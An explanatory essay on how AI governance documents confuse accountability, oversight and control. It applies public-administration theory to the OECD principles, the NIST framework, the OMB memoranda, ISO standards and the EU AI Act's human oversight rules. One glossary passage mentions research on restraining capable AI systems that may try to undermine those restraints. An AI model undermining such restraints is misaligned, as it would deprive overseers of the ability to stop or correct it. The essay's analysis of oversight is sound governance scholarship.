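# How AI governance texts confuse accountability, oversight and control

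## What accountability, oversight and control mean

Accountability, oversight and control are related ideas about how people govern organisations and machines. Accountability concerns who must explain and justify conduct, and to whom. Oversight concerns who watches, and control concerns who can direct, change or stop a system. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), legislators, standards bodies and companies promise all three, often in a single sentence, and often use one word where they mean another. Scholars of public administration and of company boards studied the differences well before AI policy adopted the terms, and their definitions are the most exact.

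A short invented clause, of the kind a bank might write into its policy on automated lending, shows how the words run together:

> The bank ensures accountability for its lending system through appropriate human oversight, so that the system remains under control at all times.

A bank could comply fully with this clause and still have nobody able to halt a run of bad decisions. An employee who skims a monthly report would meet the requirement for "human oversight". "Under control" does not specify who has control. The employee may have authority to suspend the system, or may have to ask another department that is free to refuse. "Accountability" does not specify who must answer for the system or to whom. If the system wrongly turned down a thousand applicants, the clause would not establish whether the employee, the head of lending or the software supplier had to explain the error, who would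 hear the explanation, or what would follow if it were inadequate.

### Accountability as a relation

The English word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required property holders in England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, retells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), partly to point out that the relationship has since reversed and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. He wrote when critics regularly accused EU institutions of "accountability deficits", and he wanted a way to establish whether such a deficit existed.

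Bovens separates a broad sense of "accountable" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, the word praises an official or agency for behaving well, which covers openness, fairness, efficiency and much else. One scholar he cites says accountability is present when public services are good, cheap and courteous. Another divides it into transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness, which are themselves umbrella terms. Bovens writes that the concept, used as a slogan, resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Claims that someone is accountable in this sense are hard to check because the standards vary with the role and the speaker.

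In the narrow sense, accountability is a relationship that either exists or does not. Bovens breaks it into seven elements:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a board. The obligation may be legal, or it may rest on custom, as when officials brief the press.

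Several things that people call accountability fail this test. Publishing information helps a forum, but publication alone does not make the actor answer to any particular forum. Consulting the public before a decision also fails, because accountability concerns past conduct. Accountability can still affect future decisions, since people who expect to explain themselves tend to adjust their plans.

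Scholars have disagreed about the seventh element, that the actor may face consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens sides with those who also require possible sanctions, arguing that without them the actor is only supplying information and commits to nothing. Sanctions need only be possible, so a regulator that rarely fines anyone may still hold firms to account if they know that it could. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward actors. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

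Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and almost any well-known organisation may suffer bad publicity for almost anything it does. The seventh element, that the actor may face consequences, therefore excludes rather few cases. Whether a relationship counts as accountability then depends more on the other elements, above all on the obligation to appear before a particular forum that can ask questions.

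The political scientist Arthur Lupia, whom Bovens quotes, offers a rival definition that does not require any explanation. He counts an agent (who carries out a task) as accountable to a principal (who delegates it) if the principal can control the agent. The two definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can control the pupil's car, so on Lupia's definition the pupil is accountable to the instructor even if neither of them ever speaks. A surgeon may have to answer to a court for a botched operation that no judge could have directed or stopped. Bovens would call that accountability, but on Lupia's definition it is doubtful, unless one argues that the threat of damages steers surgeons much as an order would.

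Bovens partly accepts that argument. He writes that accountability is one form of control, and that many other forms don't involve it. Orders, directives, financial incentives and laws all direct behaviour, but none of them in itself obliges anyone to explain anything to a forum.

His own list of consequences blurs the boundary between accountability and control, because it includes the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. A body with that veto has control over the decision. For example, a hospital ethics committee may question a researcher about a proposed trial and then forbid it. The questioning and the researcher's duty to justify the proposal belong to accountability, while the power to forbid the trial is control. If the committee could forbid trials without hearing anyone, it would still have control, but the researcher would no longer be giving an account. A veto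 in a legal text therefore doesn't show that anyone has to explain their decisions.

Even where a forum exists, it may struggle to find the right actor. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 of "the problem of many hands": so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot work out who did what. Committees draft a policy, other desks amend it, and staff move on before the results appear. Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can respond:

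- It can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, and skip the search for individuals.
- It can start at the top, so that the minister or director takes the blame in public and questions subordinates in private.
- It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks suitable only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet of equals.
- It can judge each person by that person's own contribution, as a medical disciplinary tribunal does.

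Bovens finds judging each person individually the most morally adequate approach. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, he sees a substantial difference between a director who ordered secret accounts, a head of finance who condoned them and a statistician who only processed data. This approach is also the hardest for the forum, which has to reconstruct who did what, and that is difficult to see when many people were involved.

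Actors face what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A public body may answer to elected politicians, courts, auditors, professional associations and interest groups at the same time, and each applies different standards. Describing a body as "accountable" is therefore incomplete unless the description names the forum.

### Control and oversight on company boards

Bovens describes control as "having power over" and does not define oversight. *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (Cullen and Brennan, 2017), which examines the boards of investment funds, is more helpful on oversight. A promoter, typically a large financial firm, designs the fund, writes its prospectus, selects its directors and in practice picks the contractors who do the work. The fund usually has no employees, but in law it is a separate company and its board is responsible for it.

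In 2009 and 2010, one of the two authors conducted 25 interviews with 21 fund directors, 14 of them non-executives and seven executives of the promoters. The authors then tested their theory on a group of six of these directors. None of the interviewees described their role as control. "It's oversight; it cannot be control," one non-executive said. Another explained that the people working on the funds were scattered across different firms and places, so there was no office to walk into and nobody there to instruct. Promoters decided whether to merge or close a fund, and the board ratified the decision afterwards.

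Earlier writers agreed little on what these terms meant. Herman defined control in 1981 as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whether directly or through influence on those who decide. Kanda took oversight in 2000 to mean monitoring other people's activities "and not doing things directly". Ide held in 2003 that oversight also required a board to control major questions of pay.

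Cullen and Brennan sort the terms in a grid, by whether someone observes managers directly or from a distance and whether that person can take direct action. Direct observation is monitoring if the observer cannot act and control if they can. Oversight is observation from a distance by people who cannot act directly and can get results only through another party, in this case the promoter. Shareholders who vote down a pay package or withdraw their money are in the last box, because they act from a distance.

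The interviews are better evidence for the description of fund boards than for the grid as a general vocabulary. All the non-executives lived in Ireland, and the paper presents its categories as ideal types which real boards blur. One director mentioned overseeing and monitoring almost together. The grid also ties control to close observation, which fits poorly outside fund boards, since a person can unplug a machine without having watched it.

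US regulators require fund boards to bargain hard over fees and to approve the investment manager's contract every year. Those tasks call for control, yet the regulators describe the boards' role as "oversight". Cullen and Brennan warn of an "expectations gap", in which investors may neglect to watch a fund because they assume the board is in charge of it.

Oversight is watching or reviewing a system, or the people who run it, with or without the power to act on the findings. A workable definition can't require that power, because officials use "oversight" both for people who can act and for people who cannot. Control is the power to direct, limit, change or stop what a system or organisation does, a definition close to Herman's wording. Whether a given overseer also has control has to be established case by case.

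"Control" has other senses that cause confusion in AI policy. In management standards it can mean any measure that changes a risk, such as a locked door or a training course. Using the full term "risk control" keeps that meaning separate. Bovens notes that French *contrôle* is narrower and more reactive than the English word. He adds that French, German, Dutch and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and, when he wrote, did not distinguish it from "responsibility". Translation can therefore lose a distinction that was carefully made in the original text.

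AI safety researchers also use these words in technical senses. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) define control as both monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. "Scalable oversight" is research into techniques by which less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones. "AI control" is research into restraining highly capable systems that may try to undermine the restraints. Neither term covers who must answer for a failure. Casper and Mindermann warn in the glossary that other authors use non-equivalent definitions. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose their own typology and find that writers on AI governance conflate oversight with control.

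### The precedent of EU agencies

In an earlier debate, scholars of the European Union confused accountability with control, which led them into a dilemma. Madalina Busuioc resolved it in *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009).

The debate concerned EU agencies, specialised bodies such as the European Food Safety Authority. EU legislators had set them up at a distance from the Commission, the EU's executive, and most of the founding acts required the agency to be independent of politicians. As the agencies multiplied and gained discretion, critics asked who would keep them in check. They argued, roughly, that bodies with this much power must be accountable, that being accountable means being under somebody's control, and that a body under somebody's control is not independent. On this reasoning, every gain in accountability reduces the agencies' independence, and they need both.

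Busuioc rejects the second step, arguing that control conflicts with independence but that accountability in Bovens's sense is compatible with both an agency's freedom to decide and its distance from politics. A parliament can question a director about last year's decisions without making this year's. Accountability matters most where control has ended, because a principal who still made every decision would have little reason to demand an account from the agent.

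To make the difference visible, she divides control by time:

- Prior control fixes the agency's mandate before it starts work. It includes the founding regulation, the financial rules and the procedures for choosing staff.
- Ongoing control is informal steering while the agency works. A principal intervenes in decisions that the mandate left to the agency, and so takes back part of what it delegated.
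- After-the-fact control is accountability. The European Parliament examines the budget and hears the director, the Court of Auditors checks the accounts, and the Ombudsman can look into the agency's conduct.

All the agencies had a mandate, so Busuioc's three scenarios differ in the other two respects. In the first, the agency makes its own decisions within its mandate and then answers for what it did. "No one controls the agency, and yet the agency is accountable," she writes, and the supposed dilemma disappears. In the second, the principal steers the agency day by day, and the agency is independent in name only. In the third, which most scholars feared, the agency is independent but not adequately accountable to anyone.

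Scholars had overlooked the second scenario, largely because they read the founding regulations and assumed that agencies worked as described. Busuioc interviewed agency directors and national representatives on management boards. The Commission generally had a single formal vote on each board, but a director told her that in practice it had a veto. "If the Commission is strong, it will make everything dead," a board member at another agency said. One agency adopted its work programme only provisionally while it waited for the Commission's opinion, then wrote that opinion into a new programme without voting again.

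Money explains much of this. The Commission's power to propose the agencies' budgets was a prior control, but the Commission also used it as leverage over decisions that were formally the agencies' own. Money only partly explains the exceptions. Agencies that financed themselves sometimes outvoted the Commission, but a board member at an agency that depended on the EU budget also reported greater freedom, and the Commission had no vote there. Busuioc presents the interviews as a test of plausibility and quotes only a handful of officials. The interviews establish that ongoing control happened at some agencies, though not how common it was, and this is enough to show that legal separation is poor evidence of independence.

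Busuioc's analysis implies that accountability and control can fall to different bodies, in Brussels and well beyond it. An agency might have to answer to Parliament for a decision that the Commission had pushed through behind closed doors, while the Commission would not have to answer for it. Busuioc quotes the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, who suggests that politicians might like such an arrangement because they can blame an "independent" agency when a dangerous medicine reaches the market, provided that the public believes the agency is independent.

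A footnote adds a fourth scenario, in which a principal controls an agency whose own accountability is deficient. Busuioc sets it aside as less of a problem because the agency has little discretion to answer for. That holds only if the principal answers in the agency's place. She reaches the same conclusion later in the article, arguing that the burden of accountability should shift towards whoever really decides.

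Busuioc adopts Bovens's definition of accountability but excludes direct intervention, whereas Bovens allows a forum to block a decision. The Commission's informal veto shows why the distinction is useful. It resembles in form the veto on Bovens's list of consequences, but the interviewees described a warning in a preparatory meeting or a threat to withhold funds, with no public account from either side.

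### Three questions

Together, these studies suggest a test for any text that promises accountability, oversight or control:

1. Who can see what the system does?
2. Who can change or stop it?
3. Who must answer to whom, and with what consequence?

The questions correspond to oversight, control and accountability, but they do not depend on the words a drafter chose. A veto counts under the second question whatever the text calls it. Possible answers to that question include a human in the loop, who must act before a system produces a decision, and a human on the loop, who can correct or stop a system that otherwise runs without them. Each question needs to be asked about both the rules and the practice, because a single vote on a management board may in reality be a veto, and a formal power may be one that nobody has the time or information to use.

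The bank's clause would pass if it read: "The duty manager sees each refusal before it goes out and can suspend the system. The manager must explain errors to the audit committee, which can remove the manager from the post." This version is hardly longer than the original, but it is riskier for the bank because an outsider could check whether it is true.

The three questions can each be answered yes or no for any one person, which gives eight combinations. A person for whom all three answers are no is uninvolved. The other seven combinations all occur in everyday life.

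| Can see | Can change or stop | Must answer | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A bus driver, who watches the road, can brake, and must explain a collision to the police |
| Yes | Yes | No | A shopper beside an escalator's emergency button, whom nobody will question for failing to press it |
| Yes | No | Yes | A call-centre supervisor who watches the queue grow and must explain it to head office, which alone can hire staff |
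| Yes | No | No | A neighbour who watches a building site through the fence |
| No | Yes | Yes | A restaurant owner who never enters the kitchen but could close it, and who must answer to the food inspector |
| No | Yes | No | A donor who never reads a charity's reports and can end its funding at any time |
| No | No | Yes | The honorary president of a club, who must answer to the members for an accident they neither knew of nor could have prevented |

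An arrangement can be sound even if no one person in it has oversight, control and accountability. For example, a lifeguard on a tower may see a swimmer in trouble while a colleague in a boat makes the rescue, and the head of the beach patrol answers to the town for both of them. This works as long as the lifeguard can alert the colleague in time and the head of the patrol has authority over how the two of them work.

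## International principles, US federal guidance and ISO standards

People who draft AI laws and company policies take much of their vocabulary from a small group of documents that governments and standards bodies published between 2018 and 2024. If one of those documents does not specify who can stop a system, later rules that copy its wording will have the same gap.

### The OECD principles and two European texts

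In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The Recommendation is a political commitment without legal force. Its principles apply to "AI actors", meaning every organisation or individual with an active part in an AI system's life, including whoever operates it.

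The 2019 principles do not contain the word "oversight". Under them, AI actors should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", but the principles do not specify what a person should be able to determine. Under the only sentence on accountability, AI actors are accountable for whether their systems work properly and for following the other principles, depending on their roles and the context. Bovens's definition also requires a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences, which the sentence does not identify.

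The OECD revised the text in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The revision changed the wording on all three ideas:

| | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including to address misuse |
| Control | No clause | Systems that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
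| Accountability | One sentence on proper functioning and respect for the principles | The same sentence, with added paragraphs on traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct |

The override clause is the largest improvement because it distinguishes stopping a system from watching it. It does not specify who should be able to stop the system. The OECD's summary of the revision describes systems that people can override or decommission "by human interaction", but the clause itself omits those words. An automatic cut-out would satisfy the clause, and a switch that only a distant supplier can operate might too.

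The OECD put traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions, under safety in 2019 and moved it to accountability in 2024 as a better fit. The records are meant to allow analysis of a system's outputs and "responses to inquiry". That phrase implies that somebody inquires, which is the closest the principles come to describing a forum. Under a separate principle, people harmed by a system should get information that lets them challenge its output. The principles do not identify who would hear the inquiry or the challenge.

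Both versions adjust the duty to manage risks to each actor's "ability to act". Neither uses those words in the accountability sentence, even though a clerk who operates a system and the clerk's employer are both AI actors. The reference to "roles" allows readers to expect less of the clerk but does not require them to.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission had published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* a month before the OECD acted. "Human agency and oversight" is the first of the group's seven requirements and accountability is the last. The guidelines are more precise than the OECD principles about oversight, and describe three arrangements:

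- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The group considered this neither possible nor desirable in many cases.
- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while developers design the system, and monitors it once it is running.
- With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and can decide when and how to use it.

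These arrangements give people quite different powers. The group's definition of "human on the loop" gives a person less power than the phrase usually suggests, since someone who can intervene during design but only monitor afterwards may be unable to stop a running system. A contract that uses the phrase therefore has to specify which meaning applies. The guidelines are clearer on accountability, in which they include audits, reporting of harm and redress for the people affected. EU legislators later made human oversight a legal requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act.

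The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 8 of the treaty covers transparency and oversight, and a separate Article 9 covers accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Other articles require remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. However, the treaty applies "oversight" to two different things. Article 8 concerns oversight of activities involving AI systems, while Article 26 requires each state to set up a body or other mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty. A government could point to an active supervisory authority under Article 26 even if the users of a particular system had nobody overseeing it.

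There is a good case for broad wording in these texts. Countries hold officials and firms to account through different institutions, such as administrative courts, ombudsmen or sectoral regulators, and a common text that named one of them would exclude states that rely on another. The word "accountability" is also hard to translate, as Bovens described. The OECD recommendation has official versions in English and French, and the French heading for the accountability principle is "Responsabilité". A detailed rule about off-switches would quickly become outdated, and would suit a factory robot better than a system that ranks job applicants. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last, and asked readers to treat the principles as a whole.

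This defence assumes that somebody later supplies the detail that the principles leave out. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) calls the documents that do so "intermediate instruments". They have to be specific enough for an office to follow, yet general enough to cover very different systems. The paper's examples of US government systems range from one that detects invasive bullfrogs to one that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. Two sets of US guidance were meant to supply this detail, and only one is binding.

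### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary. NIST organises it into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides each function into outcomes that an organisation should achieve. The relevant outcomes are spread across three of the functions:

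- **Roles.** Under "govern", the organisation documents who is responsible for managing AI risks, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about them. Another outcome asks it to distinguish the roles of the people who use AI systems from the roles of those who oversee them.
- **Oversight.** Under "map", the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
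- **Control.** Under "manage", it has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that do not perform as intended, and it assigns responsibility for using them.

NIST deserves credit for the separation, especially for the outcome on deactivation. That outcome calls for both a working mechanism and people who understand that using it is their job, so it goes further than the OECD's clause.

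The links between the outcomes are weak. The oversight outcome refers back to the organisation's own policies under "govern", but no outcome requires the person who oversees a system to be able to deactivate it, or even to know who can. An organisation could assign oversight to a compliance team and deactivation to its engineers, and achieve both outcomes without giving the compliance team a way to contact the engineers. The responsibilities are also internal. Executives "take responsibility" for decisions about risk, but NIST names no outside forum to which they must explain those decisions, and a voluntary framework could hardly create one.

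Friedler and Selbst raise the more basic problem that NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation willing to accept high risks could therefore apply the framework successfully while doing little or nothing to reduce them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than a statute but carry no penalty for ignoring it.

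The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These topics are unrelated to the outcomes above. Prabhakar and colleagues, in a review of policy up to 15 August 2026, describe the framework as voluntary guidance that NIST still maintains, and cite the 2023 text.

### The US budget office's memoranda

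The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running the federal government, has issued binding instructions to US agencies about their own use of AI. The Biden administration's version was *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The Trump administration replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). No title on the White House list of memoranda up to late June 2026 suggests a further replacement. Neither version covers AI in national security systems.

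Each memorandum has a requirement headed "human oversight, intervention, and accountability", but the duties under it changed. In 2024, OMB told agencies to determine which decisions and actions the AI must not take without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability. If a person could not practicably intervene at once, the agency had to install a fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm. In 2025, OMB required agencies to ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". They must also have a fail-safe when this is practicable and consistent with their existing practices.

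The newer wording is broader in one respect, because every high-impact use now needs all three safeguards. But agencies no longer have to work out which decisions the AI may not take alone, which would have given an auditor something to check. In 2024, an agency had to provide a fail-safe to compensate when no person could step in. In 2025, the fail-safe became a separate duty with two qualifications.

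The cuts made the 2025 memorandum's logic less clear, as one footnote shows. Both versions give the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act before anyone could approve it. In 2024 the example illustrated when agencies could do without immediate human intervention. The 2025 text drops that exception, but the footnote still explains why requiring human intervention "would not be practicable in this case". Friedler and Selbst estimate that OMB cut the memorandum from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and they often cannot tell whether a deletion reflects policy or a wish for brevity. Friedler contributed to the 2024 version while working at the White House, but the two emphasise how much of it survived.

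The 2024 memorandum confused oversight with accountability. It required agencies, where practicable, to let people appeal against harmful decisions made with AI. An agency that could not offer an appeal had to create "appropriate alternative mechanisms for human oversight of the AI" instead. An appeal lets the affected person demand that somebody reconsider and perhaps reverse the decision, whereas oversight may involve only an official who checks a sample of cases each year without hearing from anyone affected. The 2025 version omits that fallback and provides for human review and an appeal "when appropriate".

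#### What an agency must do

OMB's M-25-21 does not define oversight, intervention or accountability, so an agency has to infer most of its duties from the surrounding requirements, which cover some of the three more fully than others.

The memorandum requires agencies to test a high-impact system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, with periodic human review where feasible. Agencies must also train the staff who operate the system and provide "oversight for operators", which means that somebody watches the staff as well as the system. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees the agency's compliance with the rules. The memorandum therefore uses "oversight" for watching a system, its operators and the agency itself.

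An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices, which gives the agency as a whole control over the system. The memorandum does not require the agency to let the operator or the monitoring team suspend a system that starts to go wrong. One agency might reasonably decide that "intervention" requires this, but another could decide that reporting the problem to a manager is enough. The chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

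The memorandum's most useful provision on who must answer requires a named official to sign to accept the risk. Before signing, the official reads comments on the system's impact assessment from an independent reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system. The signature helps to solve Thompson's problem of many hands, because an investigator would know where to start. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who already answers for the results of the programme that uses the AI. The memorandum does not set out who would question that official after a failure or what consequences could follow, so these would have to come from ordinary employment rules or from Congress.

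The agency itself is accountable to a clearer forum, OMB. It must document its practices and be ready to report them in "periodic accountability reviews", and it must stop using the AI if it does not comply. When a commenter on the 2024 version doubted that OMB had the legal power to require agencies to stop, OMB (2024) replied that its directions, including this one, rested on statute.

Elsewhere in the 2025 memorandum, OMB uses "accountability" in the broad sense that Bovens criticised. Under the heading "Ensuring Accountability", it advises agencies to track their need for staff with technical skills. It also promises accountability to the taxpayer through AI strategies that the public can read and understand. Both measures are worthwhile, but neither requires an official to explain a decision to anyone who can question it.

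#### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) turned the minimum practices into questions for that inventory. For each deployed high-impact use, the agency reports whether it has completed testing, an impact assessment and an independent review, and whether it has monitoring, staff training and an appeal process. The only item that corresponds to "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" is a multiple-choice question about whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe. The inventory has no field for the person who oversees the system, the person who can stop it or the official who accepted the risk.

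Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risk measures. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment shortly before the deadline, and that work on their fail-safes was still in progress.

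*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally by the little-known data site AI Analytics, breaks down the fail-safe answers for all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 uses and work in progress for 81, answered "not applicable" for ten, and gave no answer for 317. The last figure makes compliance look worse than it was, since agencies had to answer only for fully deployed uses and may have fail-safes they did not report. AI Analytics labels the item "Human failsafe", although OMB's question does not mention a human. Someone who saw only the tally might think 37 systems had a person ready to step in, but agencies could have given the same answer for a purely automatic shut-off.

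An agency can also avoid the requirement by not classifying a system as high-impact. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects matters such as rights, safety or access to housing and credit. As the deadline approached, several agencies amended their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that she found the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of a decision at all.

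When an employee makes the final decision, an agency can argue that the AI is not a "principal basis" for it, and the system then falls outside the rule that would have required meaningful human oversight. OMB partly anticipated this argument, stating that a use may be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Brookings identified 32 uses that had a risk label in 2024 and lost it in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, agencies still gave the reason that the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision.

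### Two senses of "control" in ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies use these standards to organise their work and reassure customers, so the definitions in them have wide practical influence.

ISO 31000, the general guide to risk management from 2018, defines a risk control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk" and notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same definition to AI. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance. An annex lists 38 risk controls, including an AI policy, impact assessments, event logs and a channel for reporting concerns. The organisation compares its own measures with this list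 and must justify omitting any listed control.

The auditing sense of "control" is older than AI policy. Auditors need a single word for everything an organisation does about its risks, because a risk often calls for several measures. But the phrase "extensive AI controls" can mislead readers outside the field into assuming that a company's staff can control the AI.

Two other documents deal with something much closer to control in the ordinary sense. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary standard for AI, defines controllability as the property that allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene in how a system functions. Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, the person or machine taking over must be able to observe the system's state, and the system must be able to move into another state in response. Handing over control takes time and effort, and the specification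 covers what should happen if the outcome is uncertain. ISO/IEC 22989 defines "accountable" separately, as answerable for actions, decisions and performance. It doesn't specify to whom, but the definition is clearly distinct from that of controllability.

Risk controls are measures that an organisation takes, while controllability is a property of a system. A fully controllable system may have nobody in control of it, for instance because the only engineer with the password has left. The definition of controllability also allows for intervention by "another external agent", which may be software.

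The two senses can differ widely. In an invented example, a hospital uses a supplier's AI system to cancel and rebook outpatient appointments. Before introducing it, managers assess its likely impact and decide to exclude children's clinics. They adopt an AI policy, train the booking staff, log every cancellation and open a channel for reporting concerns. The contract requires the supplier to investigate any incident within two working days. Each of these risk controls works. The exclusion protects children, for example, and the log would let the hospital trace every patient affected by a fault.

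On a Saturday morning, the system begins to cancel follow-up appointments for cancer patients. A clerk notices within minutes and reports it through the proper channel. The duty manager agrees that it is serious and phones the supplier, but the support desk is closed until Monday. The system is controllable in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989 because the supplier could suspend it with one command, but nobody at the hospital has permission to give that command. By Monday the system has cancelled several hundred appointments and logged them accurately.

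A good auditor might have found the gap beforehand. The guidance on the risk controls in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions as one way to support responsible use. This is advice on applying a risk control, so an organisation can choose other means. Even a reviewer who can reverse individual cancellations may be unable to halt the system that keeps producing them. ISO and IEC address human oversight in a separate project, ISO/IEC 42105, which they framed as guidance, not certification requirements.

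## The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight

In June 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which turned human oversight from a principle into a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

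The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Article 14 sets out what the system must allow its overseers to do, and Article 26 sets out how the deployer must choose and equip them. Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in 2026.

### What the system must allow

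The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article's five paragraphs in their July 2026 version. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because this duty concerns design, a provider could fulfil it even if the customer's staff never monitored the system.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. The overseer therefore has to catch the often difficult errors that the engineers could not remove.

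Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, a supplier of lending software could add a button that suspends refusals, or instruct banks to have a second employee check them.

Paragraph 4 contains the substance. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

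- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

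The first three abilities are oversight, meaning watching and reviewing, and the last two are control. Legislators put all five under the heading "Human oversight", so "oversight" has a broader meaning in the Act than elsewhere. A system whose overseers had only the powers of Cullen and Brennan's fund directors would not normally comply with Article 14.

The list also covers both overriding an output and stopping the system, a difference that mattered in the hospital appointments example. Unlike the OECD's override clause, the list gives these powers to people.

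However, the list does not mention time, and an overseer with ten seconds per case can override very little. It requires only awareness of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Because the abilities need only be provided where "appropriate and proportionate", a provider may argue that its system does not need all of them.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, an exception that covers many of the most likely users.

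### Whom the deployer must choose

The deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. By contrast, the US budget office's M-25-21 memorandum does not require the overseer to have such authority.

Article 26 does not specify what the authority is for. If it is read together with Article 14, the authority should include overriding outputs and stopping the system, since a stop button is of little use to an employee who is forbidden to press it. A deployer might reply that authority to report problems to a manager is enough, and could cite its freedom under Article 26 to organise its own resources and activities. Article 26 also leaves "support" undefined, though it could reasonably include enough time and access to the underlying files.

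The deployer, as an organisation, also has control. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. It must report serious incidents immediately. Because the duty to suspend falls on the organisation, an overseer who sees the danger may still depend on a manager to recognise it.

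Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that human oversight binds both parties, because it needs both a system that people can control and people to control it. Some lawyers may still read Article 14 as a matter for developers alone. Constantino accepts that it is not yet clear whether courts and regulators will apply the two articles together. They would have good reason to, since neither article alone provides both a capable person and a system that person can stop.

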